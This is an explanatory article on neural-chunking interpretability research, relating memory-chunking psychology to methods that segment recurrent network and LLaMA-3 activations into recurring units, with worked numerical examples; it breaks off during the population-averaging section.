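# Segmenting neural network activations into recurring, concept-like units

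## Chunking in human memory and activity in neural networks

Interpretability research is the study of how trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, work internally. For every word or piece of a word in a sentence, a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers at each layer. Few of these numbers have a meaning anyone can state. In one family of methods, researchers search the lists for recurring patterns, then check whether a pattern stands for something a person would recognise, such as the word "cheese", adjectives as a class, or a typical order of events in a story.

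The guiding idea comes from the psychology of memory, where *chunking* means binding several small items into one familiar unit. In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) proposed segmenting a network's activity into recurring parts, as people do with what they see and hear. The same group and two new co-authors developed the proposal in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025).

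### Chunks in human memory

In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the psychologist George Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly constant number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains. He measured information in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. After hearing a list once, people can repeat about nine binary digits (one bit each), seven decimal digits (about 3.3 bits each) or five isolated English words (about 10 bits each). The number of items falls by less than half while the information per item grows tenfold. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people who can repeat seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits, could repeat only two or three words.

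People can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. Miller called this recoding and demonstrated it with a row of 18 binary digits, 101000100111001110, far more than any listener could repeat. Splitting the row into threes gives 101 000 100 111 001 110. Naming each possible triplet with a digit from 0 to 7 leaves only six digits to remember: 5 0 4 7 1 6. In an experiment reported in Miller's paper, Sidney Smith gave volunteers five or ten minutes to study such schemes. Their spans for binary digits increased in every case, but by less than the calculated amount, which Miller attributed to lack of practice. Smith then trained himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

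Miller admitted that nobody was very definite about what a chunk is. For example, a person who repeats five short words has also repeated about 15 speech sounds. Intuitively, the words seem to be the units, but we cannot tell this from the count alone.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for chunks in the behaviour of chess players. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then had them rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. The master had no advantage when the pieces were scattered randomly, so a better general memory could not explain his success with real positions. Chase and Simon inferred that he recognised familiar groups of pieces and held a label for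 each. To find the boundaries between groups, they timed the placing of the pieces and treated a pause of two seconds or more as a boundary. A companion task, in which the players could look back at the original board, gave this threshold some independent support, because pieces placed after a single glance rarely came more than two seconds apart.

Stronger chess players recall random boards slightly better than weaker ones, although textbooks said for two decades that they did not. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, which had three participants. The advantage is roughly one piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five pieces on real positions. Random boards occasionally contain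 familiar groups of pieces by chance, and masters know more groups. Scrambled material is therefore a useful but imperfect control. The original version of chunking theory also needed amending because, in *Templates in Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), experts shown up to five boards in succession recalled more pieces than it predicts.

Infants can learn simple chunks in minutes, whereas a chess master needs years to build up a store of them. In *Statistical learning*, Aslin and Saffran (2025) review the research that grew out of an experiment they ran with Elissa Newport in the 1990s. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a child who doesn't yet know any words needs another cue to find the boundaries. The experimenters played 8-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech in which nonsense words such as *golabu* and *padoti* followed one another without pauses. The only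 cue to the boundaries was the *transition probability* from one syllable to the next, which is the number of times syllable Y comes directly after syllable X divided by the number of times X occurs.

A short stream shows how the clue works. Take three words, *golabu*, *padoti* and *bidaku*, and run them together as

golabupadotigolabubidakupadotibidakugolabu

The table follows the stream from its first syllable to its seventh. It leaves out the final *bu*, after which nothing comes.

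| Transition | Times the first syllable has a successor | Times it is this successor | Transition probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| go → la | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| la → bu | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| bu → pa | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| pa → do | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| do → ti | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ti → go | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The probability falls only at the end of each word. The infants heard four words, and no word came twice in a row, so the probability fell from 1 to about a third. Afterwards they heard single three-syllable strings, each for as long as they kept looking towards a light. In the harder of two versions, they listened for an average of 7.60 seconds to strings that straddled a word boundary and 6.77 seconds to words. Researchers take longer listening as a sign that the infants find a string new. The difference was less than a second, in a sample of 24 infants, but it appeared in both versions.

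In a stream like this one, pairs inside a word are also more frequent than pairs across a boundary, so counting pairs would find the words too. Pair frequency and transition probability diverge when some words are more common than others. A pair inside a rare word may occur no more often than the pair formed where two common words meet, but its transition probability is still 1. A follow-up study, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (Aslin, Saffran and Newport, 1998), identified transition probability as the statistic that infants used. Aslin and Saffran add that learners can also use pair frequency.

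"Chunk" has many senses, and Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, complain that researchers often mix them up. The senses share the idea of a collection of elements with strong ties to one another and weak ties to the elements of other chunks. Deliberate chunking is conscious and serves a goal, as when Smith renamed his binary digits. Automatic chunking happens without awareness, as in chess expertise or learning a first language, and its units are harder to identify because nobody has defined them on purpose. Computer models of the mind differ even more in what they call a chunk. In ACT-R it is a piece of factual knowledge such as "2 + 2 = 4", in Soar it is a rule that pairs a condition with an action, and in CHREST it is a node in long-term memory. Chunking theory is still in use, and Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective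 Natural Concepts*, present a chunking model that learns categories from literature, chess and music.

Chunks in an artificial network most resemble the automatic kind, because any units the network has come from training rather than design. In psychology, chunks matter because short-term memory holds only a few items, but Wu and colleagues do not claim that networks have such a limit. Their argument relies on the limited capacity of the researcher, who cannot follow thousands of numbers at once but could follow a few dozen recurring patterns.

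### What a network offers for segmenting

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into *tokens*, each a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model then processes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which produces an *activation vector*, or hidden state, for every token position. This vector is a list of d numbers, and the chunking papers call each of its coordinates a *neuron*. LLaMA-3-8B, the openly available model that Wu and colleagues used for most of their language experiments, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096. At any one layer, a text of n tokens gives a sequence of n points in d-dimensional space. In LLaMA-3-8B, the activation vectors for a 100-token paragraph contain about 13 million numbers across all layers.

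The vector at a position depends on the earlier tokens as well as the current one. The word "cheese" produces different vectors in a recipe and in a joke, so any method for finding recurring units needs a rule for how much vectors can differ and still count as the same unit.

It is hard to identify a network's concepts by examining what each neuron responds to. Researchers have found single neurons with a clear meaning, but Wu and colleagues, who survey this work, describe such *monosemantic* neurons as a small fraction of the total. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning that the same neuron is active for several unrelated concepts. If a neuron has a high value both for cheese and for court cases, a reader can't tell from that value alone which of the two the text is about, although the values of other neurons might help. A model can also deal with far more concepts than the 4,096 neurons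 in one of its layers, so there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to sort out the mixture. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activation vectors of the network they want to study. It rewrites each vector h as a weighted sum

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_K v_K

in which v₁ to v_K form a learned dictionary of directions, with K usually much larger than d, and the weights f₁ to f_K change from position to position. Training pushes the sum to match h closely while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. An *SAE feature* is one dictionary entry together with its weight at each position. The hope is that each feature answers to one concept even where the neurons do not. Nothing in the training guarantees this, because it rewards only an accurate and sparse reconstruction.

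A *probe* is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the neurons' activations with a cut-off. Researchers choose a label, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true, and train the probe to predict it from the activation vector. If the probe succeeds on new text, the vectors contain information about the label in an easily accessible form, but this does not show that the network uses that information.

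Any detector of this kind can miss real occurrences or flag false ones, so researchers report two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of real occurrences that the detector catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-occurrences that it wrongly flags. When a concept is rare, most detections can be mistakes even if the false positive rate is low. For example, a detector might flag 18 of the 20 "cheese" tokens in a 1,000-token text, along with 49 of the other 980 tokens. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, but only 18 of its 67 flags are correct.

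### A chunk as a region of activity

Wu and colleagues define a chunk geometrically, as a closed ball. The definition has three ingredients: a set C of neurons, which may be all of them or only some; a mean activity m_C, one number for each neuron in C; and a permitted deviation Δ. An activation vector h belongs to the chunk if

‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h_C is the part of h that lies in C. In words: take the neurons in C, square the difference between each one's value and its mean, add up the squares, divide by d, and check whether the result stays within the limit.

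A toy network with four neurons could have a chunk over neurons 1 and 3, with means 2 and −1 and a Δ of 0.05. The vector (2.3, 7, −0.9, −4) belongs to the chunk because the squared differences are 0.09 and 0.01, and their sum divided by four is 0.025. The vector (2.6, 7, −1.2, −4) gives 0.1, which exceeds Δ, so it lies outside. The values of neurons 2 and 4 do not affect membership.

This freedom lets one vector belong to several chunks at once, such as one for "cheese" over some neurons and one for nouns over others. Chunks also differ from SAE features, which have strengths and add together, because a vector is either inside a chunk's ball or outside it.

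The divisor is d, the total number of neurons, not the number in C. For a single chunk, this changes only the scale of Δ, but it can make comparisons between chunks misleading. A unit over 100 of 4,096 neurons may have a tiny Δ even though those 100 neurons vary a good deal, so a small Δ does not prove that a unit is tight. The inequality also does not require a pattern to recur, since one can draw a ball anywhere. Wu and colleagues add in words that a chunk is a region the activity visits frequently. Experiments are needed to find out whether such regions exist and what they correspond to.

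### The reflection hypothesis

Wu and colleagues expect such regions to exist because of their *reflection hypothesis*, the idea that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities of its training data. Language is full of repetition, from letters and words up to phrases and sentence patterns, so the activity of a network that learns to predict language should repeat in corresponding ways. As support, they cite earlier findings that networks of different designs, even with different training data, arrive at similar internal representations. Those findings suggest that something in the data shapes the representations, but they don't show whether the shared structure comes in pieces that a person could name.

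The hypothesis has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that similar inputs evoke similar states. A fixed network satisfies this almost by construction, since it applies the same calculation every time. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time and updates a single hidden state. If it receives the sequence ABCD repeatedly, its states will usually repeat in step with the letters once the effect of the starting state has faded, even if its weights are random and untrained. In a language model, the repetition begins with the input, because the model starts each token from a stored vector that is the same at every occurrence. We should therefore expect activity to recur when a word recurs, regardless of what the network has learned.

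Under the strong reading, the recurring states also match concepts, including concepts whose instances look different on the page, and the network uses those states to produce its output. Either of these claims can be true without the other. For example, a state might track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the next word. The earlier paper by Wu and colleagues leans towards the strong reading when it describes networks as "encoding these patterns within their neural computations"; the later one leaves out the word "encoding". Evidence for the strong reading has to come from comparisons that would fail if only the weak reading were true, such as a trained network against an untrained one, or from experiments that alter the activity and observe a change in the output. Wu and colleagues report some evidence of both kinds.

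### Cutting and sorting

"Segmenting" a sequence of activation vectors can mean either dividing the sequence in time or sorting individual vectors into types. Examples from Gobet and colleagues show the difference. People can chunk the row *a a a b b b a a a* by grouping it into three runs, which gives boundaries between the runs. They can chunk the list *apple, car, plane, orange, boat, banana* by categorising each item as a fruit or a vehicle, wherever it appears in the list, which gives each item a label. The infants in the syllable experiment had to find boundaries. A ball in activation space can only categorise, because whether a vector lies inside it doesn't depend on the vectors that came before or after.

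For the sentence "The old cheese shop closed", cutting might keep "cheese shop" together as one unit, while sorting might assign "cheese" and "shop" to the same type as every other noun in the text. Comparing boundaries tests the cutting, and comparing labels, for example with true and false positive rates, tests the sorting, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

Wu and colleagues propose three methods for extracting units. *Discrete sequence chunking* (DSC) turns each activation vector into a string of cluster numbers, then merges consecutive strings based on how often they occur as a pair rather than on transition probability. *Population averaging* (PA) averages the activity at known occurrences of a concept and keeps the neurons that vary little, which gives a ball in activation space used to detect that concept. *Unsupervised chunk discovery* (UCD) learns, without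 labels, a set of vectors such that each activation vector lies close in angle to one of them. It groups positions by direction alone, with no limit on how far a vector may deviate. Only DSC produces units that extend over time, and it is practical only for networks with few neurons.

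## A small recurrent network trained on letter sequences with known parts

Wu and colleagues first tried discrete sequence chunking (DSC) on a network with only 12 neurons. They created its training sequences of letters themselves, so they knew exactly where every recurring part began and ended, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

### The network and its letters

The network is recurrent, with a hidden state of 12 numbers that it updates after each letter. Wu and colleagues give its equations in an appendix to the first paper. Let x_n be the nth letter, as a vector with one entry per letter of the alphabet, and h_n the state after the network has read it. Then

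h_n = U x_n + V h_{n−1} + b

o_n = P x_n + Q h_n + c

where U, V, P and Q are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. The numbers in o_n are scores for the possible next letters, and a standard function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the true next letter gets a high probability.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three kinds of sequence. In the simplest, ABCD repeats regularly. In the second, ABCD appears occasionally in a long run of Es. In the third, the letters around ABCD are a random mixture of E, F and G. Plots of the neurons' activity showed a pattern that recurred each time ABCD did.

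For the third kind, they also measured how closely the pattern repeated. They averaged the states over all occurrences of ABCD to get a template of 48 numbers (12 neurons at four successive letters), then slid it along the sequence and computed the mean squared difference at each position. The difference was very small wherever the input was ABCD, and a simple threshold separated those positions from the rest.

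### Recurrence without training

The equation for h_n contains no nonlinearity, the bending function that most networks apply to each neuron's value. The accompanying text also describes the layer as linear. We can therefore write the state out in full by substituting the equation into itself:

h_n = (U x_n + b) + V (U x_{n−1} + b) + V² (U x_{n−2} + b) + …

The state is a constant part plus a weighted sum of the letters read so far, with one more multiplication by V for each step into the past. When two positions in the sequence share their last m letters but differ before that, the shared letters contribute equally to both states and cancel in the difference between them. That difference is therefore V^m times what it was m letters earlier. If all the eigenvalues of V are smaller than 1 in magnitude, it shrinks towards zero as m grows.

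A network with one neuron shows the effect. Let V be 0.5, let b be zero, and let A, B, C and D add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the state. The table compares two copies of this network that start in very different states and then read the same word.

| Letter read | Copy starting at 0 | Copy starting at 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| C | 4.25 | 5.25 | 1 |
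| D | 6.125 | 6.625 | 0.5 |

The weights in this example are arbitrary and untrained, yet both copies end the word in nearly the same state. A nonlinearity would not change the conclusion as long as the influence of old letters still fades. *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, 2004) reports that when nonlinear networks start with small weights, their states already form clusters before training that correspond to the most recent inputs.

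Random letters before ABCD make the network's states differ at A, but the states become more similar as the network reads the rest of the word. The close match between the template and the occurrences of ABCD is therefore weak evidence for the reflection hypothesis.

### Discrete sequence chunking, step by step

DSC first turns each state into a string of 12 digits, one per neuron. It groups each neuron's values over the whole sequence into a few numbered clusters, and the neuron's digit is the number of the cluster that contains its value in that state. The digits are only labels, so cluster 4 doesn't necessarily hold higher values than cluster 3.

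Wu and colleagues print the result for a network trained on ABCD among Es. Each string has 12 digits from 0 to 4, so about 244 million strings are possible (5 to the power of 12), but the printed table has 16. Six of them are shown below as examples, with a short name for each in the last column.

| State as a string | Letter just read | Short name |
|---|---|---|
| 032010212204 | E | r |
| 221103343111 | A | a |
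| 213211131132 | B | b |
| 144304324321 | C | c |
| 040322404444 | D | d |
| 300000000020 | E | e |

The second stage builds a vocabulary of units that can span several letters. The vocabulary starts with every distinct string, and DSC labels the most frequent one the *null state*. DSC then counts how often each unit directly precedes another and takes the K most frequent pairs. It merges a pair into a new unit if the pair's count reaches a chosen threshold and neither member is the null state. It then segments the sequence again with the enlarged vocabulary and repeats the counting and merging.

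Suppose the network reads EEABCDEEEABCDEEABCDEE. Suppose also that the first E after a D always gives the state e, and that any further E gives r, the state in which the network rests during a run of Es. The states are then

r r a b c d e r r a b c d e r a b c d e r

The state r occurs six times and every other state three times, so r is the null state. Let the threshold be three, and suppose DSC merges one pair per round, taking the leftmost when several are equally frequent.

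| Round | Pair merged | Sequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b | r r ab c d e r r ab c d e r ab c d e r |
| 2 | ab + c | r r abc d e r r abc d e r abc d e r |
| 3 | abc + d | r r abcd e r r abcd e r abcd e r |
| 4 | abcd + e | r r abcde r r abcde r abcde r |

After the fourth round, every remaining pair includes r, so the merging stops. Without the ban on the null state, DSC would also merge resting states with the word, because r comes before and after every occurrence of the word.

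The final unit, ABCDE, is one letter too long because the state after the first E always follows d and is not yet the resting state. The published table contains several such in-between states, so on real data the unit could run several letters past the end of the word. Boundaries found with DSC therefore mark where the activity settles, which may not be where the word ends.

In conference slides on the later paper, Wu and colleagues call these units spatial-temporal chunks because each is a pattern across both neurons and time. The strings always include all the neurons, although the general definition of a chunk allows a subset. If a single neuron falls into a neighbouring cluster, the string changes and DSC treats the state as a new one, so the method suits only small networks. If each neuron independently had a 1% chance of landing in a different cluster when a state recurs, the whole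 string would still match about 89% of the time with 12 neurons, but only about one time in a billion billion with the 4,096 neurons in one layer of LLaMA-3-8B.

### Two older merging procedures

The merging stage closely resembles a method for compressing files. *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994) describes a program that finds the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes, replaces it everywhere with a byte that the file does not use, and repeats. In the paper's example, ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, and then XYYD when Y replaces XC. Units grow quickly because a pair can contain earlier replacements. Ten substitutions reduce a run of 1,024 identical bytes to a single byte. The same procedure, called byte-pair encoding, now produces the tokens that many language models take as input.

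DSC leaves a run of identical states unchanged if the state is the null state, because its purpose is to find units that stand out from a background rather than to save space. DSC also discards the neurons' exact values in its first step, whereas a file compressed with Gage's program can always be restored exactly.

The other relative is a model of how people learn chunks, which Wu, Éltető and colleagues presented in *Learning Structure from the Ground up* in 2022. This hierarchical chunking model also starts with single items and joins neighbours into larger units. At each point it cuts off the longest unit it knows that fits the upcoming items. Before it merges a left unit L with a right unit R, it tests whether R follows L more or less often than chance would predict. The test statistic is

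χ² = Σ N (p(L,R) − p(L) p(R))² / (p(L) p(R))

where N is the number of observations, p(L,R) is the share of cases with L followed by R, and the sum runs over the four combinations of L present or absent and R present or absent. If the two units were independent, p(L,R) would equal p(L) times p(R) and χ² would be close to zero. The model considers a merge only when a value as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Of the pairs that qualify, it merges the most common.

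In a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, heads comes directly before tails about 250 times, which is frequent but no more than chance predicts. Because of its test, the 2022 model would normally leave heads and tails apart. DSC as published uses a rule that looks only at frequency, so it would merge them with any threshold below 250.

Wu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their model recovers the true hierarchy of units as the sequence becomes infinitely long. The proof assumes that the sequence comes from a generator in which units occur independently of one another. The proof does not apply to DSC, which does not test for dependence.

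That study also compared the chunking model with recurrent networks. On sequences from randomly generated hierarchies, the chunking model needed less data than a three-layer recurrent network with 40 hidden units, and its advantage grew with the depth of the hierarchy. It also behaved more like 47 human participants in a task where the units were ABC and D. Both the participants and the model began to anticipate longer stretches early on, while the network did so only after about 300 steps. Wu and colleagues wrote in the introduction that deep learning models "do not represent explicit hierarchies", but in the discussion they suggested running the chunking model on a network's hidden units to find out what the network computes. They later did something close to this with DSC.

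They had already tried the model on brain scans of 155 people aged 3 to 40 who watched a silent film. It extracted groups of brain regions that were active together, and the average group size rose slightly with age (correlation 0.23).

### Reading the letters off the states

The simplest experiment with the 12-neuron network tested whether a state's string is enough to identify the letter the network has just read. Wu and colleagues built a lookup table mapping strings to letters, and it identified every letter in the test data.

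The letter is easy to recover because it enters the state directly through the term U x_n. In both random and trained networks, reading a different letter moves the state to a different place unless the two letters have nearly the same weights in U. Finer clustering also makes recovering the letter easier. A table with many strings per letter can be perfectly accurate even if the states of one letter have nothing else in common, provided the test data contain no new strings.

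The published table shows more about what else the state contains. A, B, C and D have one string each, while E has 12. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network created extra states to distinguish Es in different contexts. The next table lists the strings from D downwards, in the published order, and counts the neurons that changed cluster from one row to the next.

| State | Letter | Neurons in a different cluster from the row above |
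|---|---|---|
| 040322404444 | D | – |
| 300000000020 | E | 10 |
| 340432012022 | E | 7 |
| 440332412200 | E | 6 |
| 400040312200 | E | 5 |
| 402040312202 | E | 2 |
| 002040312202 | E | 1 |
| 032010212202 | E | 3 |

The rows appear to be in order of time. If they are, the changes are large just after the word and mostly become smaller, as they would if the network kept a fading trace of ABCD. This trace could be useful if ABCD came at regular intervals, because the network would benefit from tracking how many Es had passed since the last ABCD. If ABCD came at random, most of the distinctions between Es would be useless for prediction, and the extra strings would be a side effect of slow forgetting. Checking whether the network predicts different letters from the different E states could distinguish these two cases.

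### Swapping one state for another

Two further experiments altered the network's activity. *Grafting* means overwriting that activity with a stored pattern to see what the network does next. Here the stored patterns were cluster centres (the average values of the clusters in a string), and they replaced the whole hidden state.

In the first experiment, the network had just read an A after an E and correctly predicted B. Wu and colleagues then replaced the network's memory with the stored state for A and gave it the letter B, and the network predicted C. With the stored state for C and the letter D, it predicted E. They conclude that the recurring states causally affect the network's behaviour.

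However, both the state and the letter changed. In ABCD each letter determines the next, and the output layer receives the current letter directly through the term P x_n, so the letter B alone could have produced the prediction C. A stricter test would change only the state, in a vocabulary where one letter can have different successors. If the words are CDAB and ABCD, for example, D should lead to A when the stored state comes from the first word, and to E when it comes from the second.

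The equations guarantee that the state influences the output. Replacing h by h′ in the output equation changes the scores by Q(h′ − h), and past letters can affect the prediction only through the state. The graft is useful as a test of the clustering. A cluster centre approximates states that the network reached, and it might have lost a detail that the prediction needs. The correct predictions suggest that it had not, at least for such easy sequences.

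The second experiment tested whether grafting could help a network learn a new word. Two identical networks learned sequences with the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN scattered among Es. Both then continued training on a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins ABCD to the end of JKLMN. In one network, Wu and colleagues replaced the network's state whenever the letter D arrived. They used the stored state that follows J and paired it with the letter K, so that the network predicted L, as it would in the middle of JKLMN. The network with the graft had the better learning curve.

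The step from D to L is the only one in the new word that doesn't already occur in ABCD or JKLMN, so the graft supplies the right answer at the only point where the network would otherwise fail. If the stored state and the letter K replace the network's own state and input, the error at that step trains the response to K, and the network gets no practice at predicting L from its own state after D. We would need to test the network again without the graft to find out whether it had learned the word or was relying on the help.

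In an appendix to the later paper, Wu and colleagues compare grafting chunks with grafting inputs. They need this control because K occurs in only one of the three training words and L always follows it, so the letter K might produce most of the benefit without any stored state. Only a benefit beyond that of the input graft could be attributed to the chunk.

### Trained and untrained networks

To study what training adds if states recur without it, Wu and colleagues used sequences containing three overlapping words, CDAB, AB and ABCD, among repeats of the letter E. They expected a trained network to develop separate states for the same letters in different contexts.

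The first paper illustrates this with AB. E follows AB when it is a complete word, and CD follows it in ABCD, so the network should treat the two cases differently. But a network that reads from left to right cannot do this when the preceding letters are the same, because its state after B does not depend on what comes next. In the later paper, Wu and colleagues use CD instead. CD leads to A at the start of CDAB and to E at the end of ABCD, and the network can tell these cases apart by the preceding letters.

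They compared trained and randomly initialised networks in ten independent runs, on four measures:

- the number of distinct strings that the states produced
- the number of units in the vocabulary that DSC built from them
- the same number without units that hardly ever occurred
- the number of units needed to cover the whole sequence

Trained networks had more distinct states and a larger vocabulary than untrained ones, whether or not rare units were counted. The number of units needed to cover the sequence was close to the number of words it contained. Wu and colleagues describe the activity of the untrained networks as more regular, with fewer distinctions between contexts.

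Untrained networks also have recurring states, as the equations predict, but training increases their variety. This increase is better evidence for the reflection hypothesis than the recurrence of ABCD, because the hypothesis predicts it and training might not have produced it. But we can't tell from a count whether the additional states match the contexts that matter.

One alternative explanation is that training simply lengthens the network's memory. After five steps, a letter keeps 3% of its influence with a recurrent weight of 0.5, as in the one-neuron example, and 59% with a weight of 0.9. A network with a longer memory splits its states according to more of the earlier letters, whether or not they are useful, so DSC finds more strings. To separate these explanations, one could enlarge the untrained network's random weights until its memory is as long as the trained network's, then repeat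 the comparison.

The trained networks also had more units in their vocabulary than the sequence had words. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may represent one word in several ways, or that the clustering may have used too many clusters. Too many clusters would create extra strings by cutting a continuous range of values at arbitrary points. If both kinds of network received the same number of clusters per neuron, this alone would not explain the gap between them, but it would still make the absolute number of chunks a poor measure of how many states the network has.

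### Sequences with more levels

The last experiment in this series varied how deeply the words were built out of other words. The vocabulary started with A, B, C and D, with E as the background. Each round joined two randomly chosen existing words into a new one. For example, the first round might make AB, the next ABC from AB and C, and the next ABABC from AB and ABC. The sequence was drawn independently from this vocabulary, with a probability of 0.8 for E and the remaining 0.2 shared among all the other words.

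As the number of rounds increased, networks trained on the sequences produced more and longer chunks. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the hierarchy in the data reappears in the networks' activity.

Each round adds a word to the vocabulary, which also makes the input more varied. A network that retains the last few letters will pass through more distinct states when those letters form more distinct combinations, so even an untrained network should show some of the same increase. The trend would support the hypothesis more strongly if it were steeper in trained networks than in untrained ones, or than when DSC processes the letters directly. A rising count also doesn't establish a hierarchy in the states. That would require the unit for ABABC to contain the units for AB and ABC, in the right order.

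### From a list of states to a working machine

Computer scientists turned the states of recurrent networks into symbols long before the chunking papers. They usually aimed to extract a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input letter. Such a machine can run on its own, so researchers can test it on sequences that are new to the network.

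For the three overlapping words, a perfect predictor needs only eight states, assuming at least one E separates any two words.

| Letters since the last E | What can come next |
|---|---|
| none | E, A or C |
| A | B, and after it E or C |
| AB | E or C |
| ABC | D, and after it E |
| C | D, and after it A |
| CD | A |
| CDA | B, and after it E |
| ABCD or CDAB | E |

The last row combines two histories because both words are over and an E must follow. DSC does not group states by what follows them. Its strings describe what the activity looks like, so two states that look different stay separate even if they lead to the same future.

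In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) began much as DSC does. They divided each neuron's range into equal intervals, so that each network state fell into one cell of a grid. From the starting state, they fed in each possible letter, noted which cell the network moved to, and repeated this from every new cell until they found no more. The cells and the moves between them form an automaton. A standard procedure then merges states that give the same outputs for any further input. This would reduce the trail of E states after ABCD to a single state if they all led to the same predictions.

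Their networks classified strings as grammatical or ungrammatical, so the researchers could compare the automaton's classifications with both the network's and the grammar's. The number of intervals affects the result, as the number of clusters does in DSC, and one network can yield several automata that fit the training data. Omlin and Giles proposed a rule for choosing among them.

A fixed grid becomes impractical as the number of neurons grows. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) avoided the grid by querying the network. Their algorithm proposes an automaton, looks for a string that the automaton and the network classify differently, and uses that counterexample to correct the automaton. It divides the network's state space only as finely as needed to resolve these differences. The search also revealed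 that some networks with perfect scores on their test data misclassified short, simple strings.

In the 2018 method, the test of a set of states is whether a machine built from them behaves like the network. Wu and colleagues do not apply a similar test to their DSC vocabularies, which contain frequent sequences of states but no rule for what the network would do after an unfamiliar letter.

### States that vary continuously

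An automaton or a list of chunks suits a network with a limited number of distinct states, but some sequences require infinitely many. For example, a source might have two hidden modes. It emits A 80% of the time and B 20% in the first mode, and the reverse in the second. After each letter, it has a 10% chance of switching modes. An observer who sees only the letters can never be certain of the mode but can calculate its probability. Starting from 50%, the probability of the first mode is 80% after A, 92% after AA and 95% after AAA. If the third letter is B instead, the probability falls to 56%. The best prediction of the next letter depends on this probability, which takes a slightly different value for almost every history.

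In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sources like this one. With three hidden modes, the probabilities form a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories trace a fractal. The researchers found a linear map from the network's activation vectors to the correct probabilities, and it reproduced the fractal well. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the finding to recurrent networks and more exotic kinds of source.

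The evidence is the fractal's match with the probabilities that an ideal observer would calculate. A fractal alone would be weak evidence, because an untrained recurrent network can also produce one. For example, if a network has one neuron, a recurrent weight of 1/3 and letters that add either 0 or 2/3, its states all lie in the Cantor set, a well-known fractal.

A finite list of chunks would describe such a network badly. With five clusters per neuron, the states for 92% and 95% might receive the same string, and the description would then omit the difference in the network's predictions. More clusters would recover that difference, but the list would keep growing and few strings would recur often enough to be useful. The letter sequences in the chunking experiments avoid this problem by design, because their words are fixed and a few states are enough to predict them.

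The number of clusters could be used to test which kind of network one has. Suppose a researcher merges all strings that lead to nearly the same later predictions, then repeats the analysis with more and more clusters. The number of states should level off at about eight if the network has learned the three overlapping words. If it has learned the two-mode source, the number should keep rising until the remaining differences are small enough to be merged.

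## Single words in LLaMA-3: averaging, detecting, inserting and removing

Discrete sequence chunking needs a network with few neurons, so Wu and colleagues used population averaging (PA) for LLaMA-3-8B. A researcher marks every occurrence of a known word in a text, averages the activation vectors at those positions, and uses the average to recognise the word in new text. Wu and colleagues compare this to how neuroscientists measure the typical response of a group of neurons to a task.

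### How population averaging builds a detector

PA works on one layer at a time. Let V be the set of positions where the word occurs, |V| the number of those positions, and h_j the activation vector at position j. If the word has several tokens, j is the position of the last one. The method has four steps.

1. Average the vectors: m = (1/|V|) Σ h_j, where the sum runs over all j in V.
2. Keep neuron i only if its value differs from m_i by no more than a tolerance at every position in V. The neurons that pass form the set C.
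3. Set the radius to the largest deviation among the occurrences: Δ = max ‖h_{j,C} − m_C‖² / d, where the maximum runs over all j in V.
4. Flag a new vector h as an occurrence of the word if ‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ.

The result is a ball in activation space, as in the general definition of a chunk. A toy layer with four neurons and a word that occurs three times shows the calculation.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
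|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Second occurrence | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Third occurrence | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.25, PA keeps neurons 1 to 3 and drops neuron 4. On these three neurons, the first occurrence equals the mean, so its deviation is zero. The second and third occurrences each have squared differences of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.06. Dividing by the four neurons in the layer gives a radius of 0.015.

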